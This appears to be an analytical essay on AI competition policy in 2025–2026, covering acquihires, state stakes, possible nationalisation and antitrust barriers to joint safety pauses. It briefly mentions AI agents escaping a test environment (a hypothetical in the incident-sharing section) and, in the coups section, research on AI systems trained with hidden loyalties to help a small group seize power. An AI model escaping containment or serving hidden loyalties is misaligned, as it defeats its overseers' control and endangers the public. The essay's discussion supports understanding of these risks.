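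Others soon copied the deal. Fridman (2026), in *When a Mass Resignation Becomes a Merger*, describes the first six in the table. The price of the seventh comes from Competition on the Merits' *Do Reverse Acquihires Really Evade Antitrust Review?*

| Date | Companies | Who moved | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Microsoft and Inflection | Nearly all staff | $650 million |
| June 2024 | Amazon and Adept | Founders, nearly two-thirds of staff | Undisclosed |
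| August 2024 | Google and Character AI | Founders, 30 employees | $2.7 billion |
| August 2024 | Amazon and Covariant | Founders, about a quarter of staff | $380 million |
| June 2025 | Meta and Scale AI | Chief executive, some technical staff | $14 billion, including a 49% stake |
| July 2025 | Google and Windsurf | Several key staff | $2.4 billion |
| December 2025 | Nvidia and Groq | Chief executive, much of the staff | $20 billion |

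Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reviewed the Inflection deal in *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection*. It treated the deal as a merger because the team and the licence together let Microsoft continue Inflection's work. The CMA added that hiring a team with the right know-how might count as a merger even without a licence.

The CMA then cleared the deal. Inflection had a very small share of UK chatbot visits and had struggled to keep its users, and competitors saw little threat in its main selling point, its chatbot's emotional intelligence. Fridman describes Inflection as a rising star with more than a million users and argues that the deal was effectively an acquisition. The CMA's decision supports her view that it was an acquisition but not that Inflection was a rising star, though its staff could be worth $650 million to Microsoft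 even if its product wasn't taking customers from competitors.

American officials have complained about these deals more than they have acted on them. The FTC opened an investigation into the Inflection deal but had published no findings by May 2026. CNA's *US FTC to scrutinize Big Tech's talent acquisition deals, Bloomberg News reports* says that in January Ferguson announced the agency was starting to examine such deals. He blamed the Biden administration's aggressive enforcement for encouraging them, according to the same report. Mondaq's *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions In Tech Industry* reports that he was considering new guidance but thought no single rule could cover every case. In March the FTC's top antitrust official said the deals appeared designed solely to avoid merger reporting (Koenig, 2026, *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule*), and the Justice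 Department's acting antitrust chief called them a "red flag", according to ICLE's *Acquihires and Antitrust*.

The FTC already has a rule against structuring a deal to avoid notification. In a case Fridman recounts, Canon paid $6 billion for a single non-voting share in a Toshiba subsidiary, while a third party bought all the voting shares for $900 and held them until Canon could take control. Canon and Toshiba settled for $5 million, less than a thousandth of the price, which a buyer in a hurry might be willing to pay.

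Competition on the Merits disputes the idea that these deals escape antitrust law. The agencies can investigate an unreported deal and sue after it closes. Avoiding the filing gives the buyer speed and an advantage in court, because judges tend to want evidence of actual harm once a deal is complete. The correction is fair, but an advantage in court is still a good reason to avoid the filing. The newsletter also denies that the Biden administration was tougher on startup deals, which is hard to reconcile with Vanderbilt's figures.

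Merger review probably influenced the form of these deals, but it can't be the only reason for them. Three of the seven came after Trump took office, and talent is scarce enough that a company may want to hire a team quickly regardless of who runs the FTC. Some of the startups might also have failed or sold themselves anyway. The CMA thought Inflection would have had significant difficulty winning customers, even though it had raised more than $1.5 billion.

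The deals may harm future entry more than present competition. In an ordinary sale, employees with shares usually profit along with the founders. In these deals, the buyer and the founders choose which employees to bring, and the rest may be left with worthless shares. Adept's investors only got their money back. After seeing such outcomes, engineers and investors may hesitate to back the next startup, so a law meant to preserve competitors could discourage new ones.

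### The large deals of 2025 and 2026

Companies still make ordinary acquisitions. SpaceX merged with xAI in February 2026. In June, days after listing its shares, it agreed to buy Cursor, an AI coding startup, for $60 billion. Asianet Newsable's *SPCX Cracks A $60B Deal Within Days Of Nasdaq Debut* reports that SpaceX would have owed $10 billion if the deal had fallen through, so the company evidently did not expect regulators to block it. The deal closed on 14 August, two months after the agreement, according to Business Standard's *Elon Musk's SpaceX completes $60 billion acquisition of AI startup Cursor*. The FTC had also reviewed Musk's purchase of Mesh Optical Technologies, which makes communication parts for data centres, and ended that review ahead of schedule in June (Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Secures FTC Clearance to Acquire SpaceX Alumni Startup* (2026)).

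The Cursor deal did not reduce the number of frontier developers, and it may have helped competition among them, since xAI had few business customers and Cursor had many. But Cursor had wanted to train more powerful models of its own, so the deal removed a possible entrant.

Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face is moving more slowly. Nvidia makes most of the chips that developers use, and in September it announced that it would buy Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, for $12.93 billion. The Justice Department is looking into whether owning the site would give Nvidia control of "a fundamental distribution point for AI", according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027 and says that Hugging Face will keep working with other chipmakers.

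The same inquiry covers the Groq deal. Mint's *Could Nvidia control how AI models reach developers?* reports that investigators have explored whether Nvidia unfairly offered more of its scarce AI chips to customers who also bought its networking equipment and Groq's processors. This supports the argument that a license-and-hire deal doesn't escape scrutiny, although Nvidia had employed Groq's engineers for months before the questions became public.

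The government could use merger review to pressure developers. The Supreme Court has ruled that presidents can remove FTC commissioners without cause. The head of the Justice Department's antitrust division left in February amid reports that she had clashed with the White House over merger enforcement, according to Mogin Law's *Companies Affected by Massive Mergers*. A developer with a deal awaiting approval would have reason to stay on good terms with the administration. There is no sign of such pressure in the Nvidia case, which began under Biden, and NDTV reports no indication that Trump is involved.

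### Computing power and capital

Given the timing, compliance is unlikely to explain why there are so few frontier developers. Inflection, Adept and Character AI all lost their founders in 2024, more than a year before California's law took effect. The five large American companies had pulled ahead by then.

Cursor gave a different reason for needing a partner. When it began working with SpaceX in April, it said it had wanted to push its training much further but was "bottlenecked by compute". Cursor was growing fast, and SpaceX soon valued it at $60 billion, but it still could not get enough chips on its own. Cursor had good reason to flatter its new partner, but its account fits what Amodei and many others have said about the industry. Kahn reports that Amodei expects AI to concentrate economic power because training and running the models takes so much computing.

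In the entry model, raising training costs from $5 billion to $20 billion would halve n + 1. Compliance would have to cost $15 billion, rather than $50 million, to have the same effect.

Many of the companies with chips and money to spare compete with the developers that need them. *Nvidia is Building a Shield of Concentrated Power* (Kirkwood, 2025) reports that the CMA has identified a web of more than 90 partnerships and investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. Even a new developer that is exempt from every safety law can still have to buy its computing from a competitor. Merger review does little to address this dependence, because a supply contract or a small shareholding may leave the developer formally independent.

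Governments can affect the number of developers much more by controlling chips than by requiring reports. American limits on chip exports make training more expensive for Chinese companies, and Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI supports a bipartisan push in Congress to tighten them. The charge of regulatory capture is stronger here than against the disclosure laws, because tighter limits would raise rivals' largest cost without raising OpenAI's. But so far the current limits have not kept Chinese open-weight developers from staying within months of the frontier.

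## State control and the idea of a single national project

Merger review and chip controls shape the market around a developer. To influence decisions inside the company, a government can buy it or accumulate enough other powers over it that ownership makes little difference. In 2024, AI governance researchers called the second route soft nationalization, meaning growing state control over private developers through many separate measures, without a change of ownership. They were responding to predictions that Washington would gather the country's best AI researchers into one state-led project, like the Manhattan Project that built the atomic bomb.

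### Why the government is unlikely to buy the developers

The 2024 argument against full state ownership was mostly practical. Investors had put more than $1 trillion into the industry. Google and Meta had built AI so deeply into their other products that the state could hardly take their AI laboratories and leave the rest of each company intact. Officials also tended to credit private competition for America's lead, and they could address most national security concerns with weaker powers.

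The price is now a larger obstacle. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* counts 43 deals in which the second Trump administration took shares or rights to acquire them, for around $30 billion in all. CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that OpenAI was seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion in autumn 2026. Buying OpenAI at that valuation would cost more than 45 times as much as the whole portfolio.

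A president could not simply seize a developer either. In 1952, Harry Truman seized the steel mills to keep a strike from interrupting production during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he needed authority from Congress. The Constitution also requires the government to pay for what it takes. These limits may not last. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by jhallard, a former employee of a frontier laboratory, assumes that a government with enough at stake will rewrite any law that prevents it from acting.

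Trump told TIME in late September that he would not nationalise the leading AI developers, according to Stan's *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Alex Karp, who runs the military software company Palantir, warned in June that supporters of nationalisation had momentum, as Fortune (2026) reported. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, argues that oligarchs should not control what he considers a weapon of mass destruction. Adam Thierer takes the opposite view in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), pointing out that people have called for central control of every major new technology. That history is a reason to be sceptical of such calls, but it does not show that the current ones are wrong.

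### How the levers add up

The 2024 analysis sorted the government's options into thirteen groups, covering management, operations, security and finance. It predicted that officials would use more of these options as security fears grew, and using one can make another easier to use. For example, in one hypothetical scenario, foreign rivals start hiring away American researchers. Officials restrict travel and place liaisons inside the companies to work out whom the restriction should cover. The liaisons could then report on many other matters as well.

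The forecast that governments would gain more ways to pressure AI developers has been more accurate than the forecast that their control would grow steadily. Trump dropped Biden's reporting requirement, Lutnick lifted the export controls on Fable 5 after 18 days, and a judge blocked the wider ban on Anthropic.

The term is also easy to apply too broadly. Governments buy from most industries and regulate nearly all of them, so a contract or a safety rule alone hardly amounts to nationalization of any kind. The term fits better when a government uses one power to reinforce another. Anthropic's promise in June to cooperate on future models is a good example, because Lutnick had kept the right to restore the controls.

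| Lever, roughly from weakest to strongest | Use on American frontier developers by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Contract terms and exclusion from contracts | Used |
| Joint research with federal agencies | Used |
| Testing, security and incident reporting | Used, mostly through voluntary agreements |
| Approval of customers | Used for Mythos 5, and informally for GPT-5.6 |
| Limits on who may work on a model | Used briefly, against Anthropic's foreign staff |
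| Licences to train a model | Neither used nor threatened by the administration; in bills before Congress |
| Orders under the Defense Production Act | Used in 2023 to demand information; threatened in 2026 to compel supply |
| Minority stake | Neither, though Trump has said he might |
| Government veto or board seats | Neither |
| Full ownership | Neither; Trump has ruled it out |

Joint research is a mild form of government pressure. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker AMD together committed more than $1 billion to the Genesis Mission, the administration's programme for using AI in science, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic и AMD вложат более $1 млрд в научную программу Трампа* (2026). The government expected to add about $100 million while cutting other research budgets. A company might contribute partly to gain the government's goodwill, but no public evidence shows that these companies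 did.

The harshest proposal in Congress would shut down frontier development rather than take it over. Under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, companies would have to stop training or modifying any model above 10^25 operations until a new federal department had issued safety rules. According to Heffernan's *Democrats' AI Spending Curtailment*, a hostile commentary, a company that broke the ban could lose its charter and forfeit its assets. The bill had not had a hearing. Democrats will control Congress in 2027, but the Associated Press, in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), expects them to struggle, partly because Trump resists anything that might slow the industry.

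### Equity stakes

In June 2026, Trump began talking about public stakes in AI developers, describing a plan in which the American public "essentially becomes a partner with the companies", according to the Miami Herald's *Trump signals interest in US owning stakes in top AI labs*. Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed collecting shares through a tax. In July, Altman reportedly discussed giving the government 5% of OpenAI and suggested that other leading developers put similar stakes into a public fund, according to Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’*. Anthropic and the administration both denied discussing a stake in Anthropic. By early December, the government owned no part of any frontier developer.

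Its model is the government's stake in the chipmaker Intel. In August 2025 the government bought 9.9% of the company for $8.9 billion and became its largest shareholder. According to Klaassen (2026), in *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State*, much of the money was grants that Congress had funded but Intel had not yet received. Klaassen contrasts such deals with earlier bailouts, calling the deals bids for control with no plan to sell the shares. Control seems too strong a word for the Intel deal, since the government took no board seat. Trump mostly talks about the profit. The stake peaked at $61 billion and later fell to about $41 billion.

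The effect of a government stake in a frontier developer would depend on its voting rights. A 5% stake in non-voting shares, like those Amazon and Google hold in Anthropic, would give the government little formal power. A golden share, which carries a veto over major decisions, would give it far more power for almost no money. Sen mentions in *Trump Floats Potential US Government Stake in Nvidia?* that the government has a golden share in US Steel.

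Even a stake without votes would create a conflict of interest. At the valuation OpenAI was seeking, a 5% stake would be worth $70 billion. Officials would put public money at risk if they recalled an OpenAI model, and the government would profit whenever a competitor did badly. Altman's fund would treat the leading companies alike but still give the government a reason to protect them from newcomers.

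### What stronger control would change inside a company

A government that wanted to replace the chief executive of OpenAI or Anthropic would have to persuade OpenAI's foundation or Anthropic's trust, or find a way around them. The US government has already put pressure on the head of a chipmaker. In August 2025, Trump called for Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over his ties to Chinese companies. Tan met Trump days later and kept his job, and Intel agreed that month to give the government a stake of about 10%.

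The Washington Post reported that Hegseth and other Pentagon leaders had discussed using the Defense Production Act as leverage over Nvidia's board. The Pentagon said the discussions "never happened" (Cook, 2026, *Pentagon denies Pete Hegseth floated wartime law to pressure Nvidia*). The Free Press Journal's *Pete Hegseth, Pentagon Officials Discussed Using Wartime Law To Pressure Nvidia Board* notes that the act does not expressly let the president choose executives. Someone familiar with the board's thinking said the directors did not see the talks as a threat. Huang denied that Trump had pressured them.

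Trump, however, said he had "convinced" the board. If that is true, he influenced the choice of a chief executive without a legal order or any government-owned shares. He also had a personal interest, since his disclosures showed about 370,000 Nvidia shares at the end of September, according to Sen. A week later he was seriously considering a government stake in Nvidia, over the objections of Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Townhall's *Trump Pushes Federal Stake in Nvidia As Cabinet Official Warns Against It* (2026).

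Officials could require security clearances for work on the most capable models, which would exclude many foreign researchers. jhallard adds that officials could speed up visas for companies that cooperate and delay them for others. This would steer talent towards favoured developers without the government having to issue a public order.

If officials classified a line of research, the developer could not publish it, and its employees could face prosecution for describing it. State disclosure laws would do little to prevent this, because California's does not apply where it conflicts with a federal contract.

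The government could go beyond approving a list of customers and become a model's only distributor. A hospital or a foreign ally would then apply to an agency for access instead of buying it from a company.

### Staff can leave, and a steel mill cannot

The Defense Production Act dates from the Korean War, when the government wanted more steel, ships and aluminium. A mill keeps working after the government overrules its owner, but jhallard argues that a frontier laboratory might not, because much of its value lies in what a few hundred people know and have never written down. Many of those people are rich enough to quit, and California does not enforce noncompete agreements that would stop them from joining a competitor.

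The essay describes a hypothetical dispute. The government first compels Anthropic to supply an existing model, which falls behind the frontier within months. It then obtains the newest model and finds that it refuses some military tasks. Finally, it orders Anthropic to train those refusals out, although officials may not be able to specify the product they want. Anthropic complies slowly, a few senior researchers leave, and reorganising their teams delays everything else. Investors and customers lose confidence. When the government rescues the company in exchange for board seats, it controls a developer that is no longer at the frontier.

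This argument is weakest in assuming that researchers have somewhere else to go. Anthropic's staff could join OpenAI or Google if the government coerced only Anthropic. If the government took control of every American developer at once, researchers who quit would have to leave the field or the country, and officials could restrict foreign jobs too. That would make departures rarer but would not make people work hard, and the essay treats a quiet loss of effort as the first sign of trouble.

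Meta's experience supports the point about tacit knowledge. The company hired leading researchers for tens of millions of dollars each but, according to the essay, still had not regained a place among the top developers by early 2026. But jhallard also expects staff to lose their leverage as AI takes over research. A laboratory that needs 15 executives and a large supply of chips would be much easier to control than one that needs 200 irreplaceable researchers. A government that waited until then could gain control with much less damage.

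### The case for a single project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the US government would be running some kind of project to build superhuman AI by 2027 or 2028. He thought the government would not have to own the companies, which might join much as defence contractors do, with their best researchers working together at secure sites. Later that year, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project.

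His most concrete argument is about security. He thought private companies could not keep their models and methods from foreign intelligence services without the government's help. Merging the companies would also leave fewer places to break into. Suppose a spy agency has a 10% chance each year of stealing from each of five developers, and the chances are independent. The chance that it steals from at least one of them in a given year is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, so a single project would be safer if its own annual risk were below that.

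Common security rules might reduce the risk of theft as much as a merger would. If they cut the risk at each of five companies to 2%, the chance of at least one theft would fall to 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%. A thief who got into the merged project would also get every company's secrets at once. The Manhattan Project had military security and a single mission, but the physicist Klaus Fuchs still passed its bomb design to the Soviet Union. The argument therefore supports government help with security more clearly than it supports a merger.

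A single project would end the race among American developers and remove Anthropic's reason for not slowing down alone. But the project could slow down only as much as its lead over foreign developers allowed. If the September estimate that open-weight models trailed the best American ones by about four months is right, the project could pause for at most about that long before others caught up. Pooling chips might lengthen the lead, while merging rival teams and losing competitive pressure might shorten it.

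The people in charge would also have to want to slow down. Aschenbrenner hoped that a comfortable lead would leave time to make the technology safe, but he justified the project largely by the need to stay ahead of China. In September, Trump rejected calls to slow development, saying "Whoever wins AI wins", CoinGape reports. Under a president with that view, a merger would end the competition between developers, but the main reason for haste, competition with China, would remain.

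### Rivals abroad and power at home

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), the research organisation Forethought tentatively concluded that merging Western AGI projects into one would make things worse, mainly because it would concentrate power. It was less certain about security and about the effect on China, which might respond to a Western state project by speeding up its own.

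In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang doubted that a rival such as China would let the United States build a technology that could give it lasting dominance. The rival might sabotage the project instead. China already treats AI as a strategic technology, so merging American developers into a single national project would reveal little about American ambitions. The merger could still make private competition look like preparation for war and give China's leaders a reason to merge their own developers. However, it might be easier for two state projects than for a dozen companies to agree on limits and verify compliance.

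Concern about power at home has a more detailed theory behind it. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar observe that anyone seizing power has always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI systems that could do those jobs would remove this check. The paper describes three ways that a small group might exploit them:

- leaders could openly make the systems obey them personally;
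- insiders could train hidden loyalties into them;
- one group could have exclusive access to abilities that nobody else can match.

A single project makes exclusive access much more likely, because no other American developer would have a comparable system with which to detect or resist a plot. It would also put any hidden loyalty into every system the government used. The paper's argument concerns how many independent groups have the most capable systems, and it does not assume that the plotters would be politicians. The head of a private company far ahead of its rivals would pose a similar danger.

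Aschenbrenner replies that a democratic government has a constitution, courts and a military chain of command, while a chief executive may answer to hardly anyone. He is right that corporate checks can be weak, and Anthropic's trust may be an example. But the state's checks have also worked unevenly, as the opposite rulings on Anthropic showed. Judges would probably defer even more to a classified project described as vital to the country's survival than the D.C. Circuit did to the Pentagon.

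A single national project would also lose most of its outside critics. Researchers from other companies, like those at Amazon who found Fable's flaw, would become colleagues with clearances, and there would be no competing product for comparison. Congressional committees and inspectors general could replace some of this scrutiny if they had enough technical staff and access to the models, but they could rarely tell the public what they found.

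A merger could include stronger safeguards, such as shared control with allies or AI systems that refuse to help anyone take power illegally. Supporters would need to secure these safeguards before the merger, because afterwards the people running the project would have little reason to accept new limits. Keeping several developers under common security rules offers many of the benefits of a merger and is easier to reverse.

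### China's controls over its developers

China's government has more power over its AI companies than the US government has over American ones, but it has not merged them either. Its most public control is registration. Since August 2023, companies have had to register any generative AI service that could influence public opinion before offering it to people in China. Registration includes a security assessment, and the company must show that its model handles politically sensitive questions acceptably. The regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024. It publishes the names of the services it accepts, which the White House does not do for models that go through its own review. The rules mostly do not apply to models that a company uses only for internal research.

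Controls on people are less formal and harder to document. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. The Information reported soon afterwards that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. Both reports relied on unnamed sources, and no published rule sets out who may travel.

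The Chinese government openly used the same powers over Manus, an AI company with Chinese founders, even though the company had moved its headquarters to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy Manus in December 2025, and China's commerce ministry began a review in January. In March the Financial Times reported that the authorities had barred two founders from leaving the country, and in April the government ordered the companies to undo the deal.

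State investment is easier to trace. In 2021, a state-backed investor took 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and appointed one of its three directors. Even a small stake can bring substantial influence when it includes a board seat. In 2025, China set up a national AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan (roughly $8 billion), slightly less than the US government paid for its stake in Intel. Chinese city governments have also invested directly in developers such as Zhipu.

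China has used several means of control that American officials have only discussed, while DeepSeek, Alibaba and others still compete and release open-weight models. Its example suggests that a state can get a great deal of control without creating a single national project. It also suggests that having several companies does little to limit the state's power when none of them can realistically defeat the government in court.

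## Antitrust law and agreements between rivals

As long as the United States has several frontier developers, they can slow down together only if they agree to or a law requires it. Antitrust law makes agreements between competitors risky, and developers have said for years that it discourages them from cooperating on safety. In September 2026, Anthropic publicly asked for a waiver. Within a week, four consumers sued Anthropic and three rivals, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow down without a waiver.

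### How Section 1 works

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits "every contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". The plaintiff must prove an agreement, so a company that delays a model on its own does not violate Section 1, even if it hopes its rivals will do the same. Since almost any contract restrains trade a little, courts read the ban as covering only unreasonable restraints.

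Courts condemn some agreements "per se", without considering the companies' reasons or the actual effect on the market. Agreements between competitors to fix prices, rig bids, divide up customers or limit output usually fall under this rule. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, quotes the Supreme Court's reason that "the probability that these practices are anticompetitive is so high". The quotation comes from a 1984 case about televised college football, but the Court did not apply the per se rule there because a sports league cannot exist unless its teams agree on some things. AI developers would struggle to make that argument, since they already build their products separately.

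For most other agreements, courts use the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. It usually takes three steps:

1. The plaintiff shows that the agreement substantially harms competition, for example by raising prices or lowering quality.
2. The companies show that it also benefits competition.
3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit.

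The choice between the two methods often decides the case. A private plaintiff who wins collects three times the loss. If a six-month delay cost customers $1 billion, the companies would owe $3 billion, and any one of them might have to pay all of it.

### Why safety is a weak defence

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court considered a code of ethics that stopped engineers from bidding against one another on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to careless work and endanger the public. The Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that Congress had decided that competition is good for the public, and that judges could not reopen that question whenever an industry claimed to be an exception.

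The decision limits what counts at the second step to benefits to competition, such as lower prices, better products and better-informed customers. Suppose a joint delay prevents someone from using a model to cause a pandemic. Most of the people it saves would never have bought an AI model, so their survival is hard to describe as a benefit in that market. Felstead thinks a court might still be more lenient with AI because the possible harm is catastrophic and falls mainly on outsiders. A judge may well want to be lenient, but the 1978 decision leaves little room to count benefits to outsiders.

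Good motives do not help much either. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers who defended poor clients jointly refused new cases until Washington, D.C. raised their fees. They said better pay would mean better representation, but the Supreme Court held the boycott illegal per se.

Developers can still argue that a safety agreement makes their products better. For example, a hospital may be more willing to buy a model if it can trust the safety tests. This argument is reasonable for joint testing but much less convincing for an agreement to keep a product off the market.

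### Four possible agreements

Suppose the five large American developers consider four agreements, starting with the least risky.

In the first scenario, developers share data about incidents, as when one company's agents escape from a test environment and the company sends the others a technical account of how they did it. A court would almost certainly apply the rule of reason. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* compares such reports to the technical data on cyber threats that federal agencies have said competitors may generally share. The antitrust risk is that a report on an unreleased model could also reveal what the model can do and when it will go on sale, and rivals might adjust their own plans. Companies can leave those details out or send reports through a neutral body.

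Developers also need to be careful about who receives the information they share. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* cites an argument that Project Glasswing, Anthropic's consortium for finding software flaws with Mythos, could violate Section 1. The consortium's members share sensitive information and get access to a model that others can't use.

In the second agreement, the developers adopt a common safety test. The rule of reason would probably apply here too, and customers would benefit from being able to compare models. But a company that helps set a passing score can influence whether its competitors pass. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit had packed a standards meeting with their supporters to keep plastic conduit out of a safety code, and the Supreme Court held that they were not immune from antitrust liability. Developers would face less antitrust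 risk if they let smaller companies take part and left each company to decide what to do about a bad score.

The third agreement is to delay releases together. Felstead examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a model's failure on a test for dangerous capabilities triggers a pause. Its developer stops work on the model and notifies the others, who stop work on similar models until everyone has met a safety threshold. The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves:

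- If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little risk.
- If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and orders the pauses, the arrangement is easier to defend. But one company's failure still stops another company's work.
- If the companies promise one another to pause, a court could treat the promise as a limit on output and condemn it per se.

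The features that would make a pause work are also strong evidence of an agreement under antitrust law: a firm commitment, a duty to notify rivals, a way to check compliance and a penalty for cheating.

The fourth agreement, a cap on the computing power used in training, is probably the hardest to defend. Amodei suggested limits on computing power, the structure of training runs and the use of AI to improve AI, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. A cap restricts safe models as well as dangerous ones, so a plaintiff could point to a less restrictive alternative, such as pausing only the models that fail a test. Checking compliance would also require each company to reveal how much computing power it planned to use, which its rivals would like to know. Because developers buy most of the world's advanced chips, chipmakers could complain that their customers had agreed to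 buy less.

A 1969 case is a rough precedent for suing companies that agree to slow down research. The Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and they settled. The carmakers' agreement made cars dirtier, whereas an AI cap would be meant to prevent harm, but after *Professional Engineers* courts may give that difference less weight than they should.

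### The European Union

EU law allows more clearly for the benefits of an agreement. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, but exempts those that improve products or promote technical progress, provided that consumers receive a fair share of the benefit, the restriction is indispensable, and substantial competition remains. Sharing test methods could probably meet these conditions, while a slowdown by every leading developer would have trouble meeting the last one. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026), discussing pricing software, notes that the European Commission can also act against concerted practices or exchanges of information without proving a formal agreement. In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond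 what the law required. A company that accepted a pause in Washington could therefore still face an EU antitrust case.

### The withdrawn guidelines and other sources of reassurance

In 2000 the Justice Department and the FTC published guidelines on collaboration among competitors. The agencies withdrew them in December 2024, saying the document relied on outdated policy and did not reflect later developments in the law. Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the FTC's chair, voted against the withdrawal and later said it had "left millions of businesses in the dark".

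The two agencies opened an inquiry into new guidelines in February 2026 and took comments until May. Several groups, including the research organisation RAND and the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, asked them to cover AI safety. The agencies were still working on the update in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). In September the Justice Department was reportedly considering guidance on AI safety.

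The old guidelines would have given little protection to a coordinated slowdown. They described "safety zones", types of collaboration that the agencies would not normally challenge. One covered companies with no more than 20% of the market between them. Another covered joint research if at least three other independent groups could do similar work. The five largest American developers would together exceed the 20% limit, and they could meet the research condition only if foreign or smaller companies counted among the independent groups. Neither zone covered agreements that are illegal per se.

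A company can also ask the Justice Department to state in a business review letter whether it would currently challenge a specific plan. The FTC offers similar advisory opinions. Both often take months, and Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* calls this too slow for researchers who have just found a flaw that may affect several companies' models. But companies could wait for a letter before setting up a standing arrangement, such as a common test or a permanent channel for reporting incidents.

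The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research more formal protection. Courts must judge qualifying ventures under the rule of reason, and companies that notify the agencies pay actual damages instead of triple damages if they lose. In the earlier example, this would cut the bill from $3 billion to $1 billion. Felstead (2026) explains in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that the act's definition is broad enough for many safety projects, but the act expressly excludes agreements to restrict output. He suggests that Congress could add an exception for temporary, reviewable limits tied to a specific danger.

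Cybersecurity is the most encouraging precedent. In 2014 the agencies found that some companies were reluctant to share threat data because their lawyers had warned them about antitrust law, and announced that properly designed sharing was unlikely to be a problem. Companies still had doubts, so in 2015 Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which lets companies share certain threat information for cybersecurity purposes without violating antitrust law. Felstead sees some merit in the view that the act's wording already covers some AI safety research, but he would not rely on it. The act also has an expiry date, so its protection depends on renewal.

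### What the Frontier Model Forum's members share

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body made up of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Musk's SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, is not a member, and neither is any startup. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities in their models, threats such as attempts at misuse, and worrying new capabilities. OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's models that year. Both projects came after the agencies withdrew the guidelines, so the withdrawal did not stop this kind of work.

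Antitrust law may have limited how OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. Felstead points out that they tested only models they had already released, possibly because they feared that sharing unreleased ones would attract regulators. They may instead have wanted to protect their secrets.

Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, gave more direct evidence in testimony to Congress about distillation, the use of one model's answers to train another. American developers accuse Chinese companies of using deceptive accounts to do this on a huge scale. Meserole said the Forum's members had taken "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it. Their caution is understandable, because a joint decision to cut off certain customers could look like a boycott.

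Distillation is an awkward example of lost safety work, because stopping it would also protect the companies' revenue from cheaper competitors. They therefore have a commercial reason to want an antitrust exemption. That motive also makes the legal explanation more believable, because the companies had both safety and commercial reasons to work together and, by Meserole's account, still held back.

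### The request for an exemption

Amodei made his request in an essay on 12 September calling for slower AI development. Holland & Knight quotes him saying that some useful forms of coordination "will require government support", which he described in a footnote as "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions". He also wrote that the government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

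A waiver for conversations would not clearly cover a joint limit on training, and by October companies were apparently asking for more. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported that AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a "broad exemption" that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Such an exemption could be called narrow because it would apply only to safety, but also broad because it would let competitors agree on how fast to improve their main products.

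OpenAI took a different position. Two days after Amodei's essay, Altman said the company would not wait for an exemption or a new law. Chris Lehane, its top lobbyist, then said that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and did not need a waiver to discuss it.

The administration sent mixed signals. Ferguson said on 15 September that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", an attempt to protect established companies from new competitors. He was giving his personal opinion and said Trump would set AI policy. Stanley Woodward, who was running the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more receptive. He thought existing law allowed some safety cooperation and promised that any frontier developer with a concern "would get a meeting".

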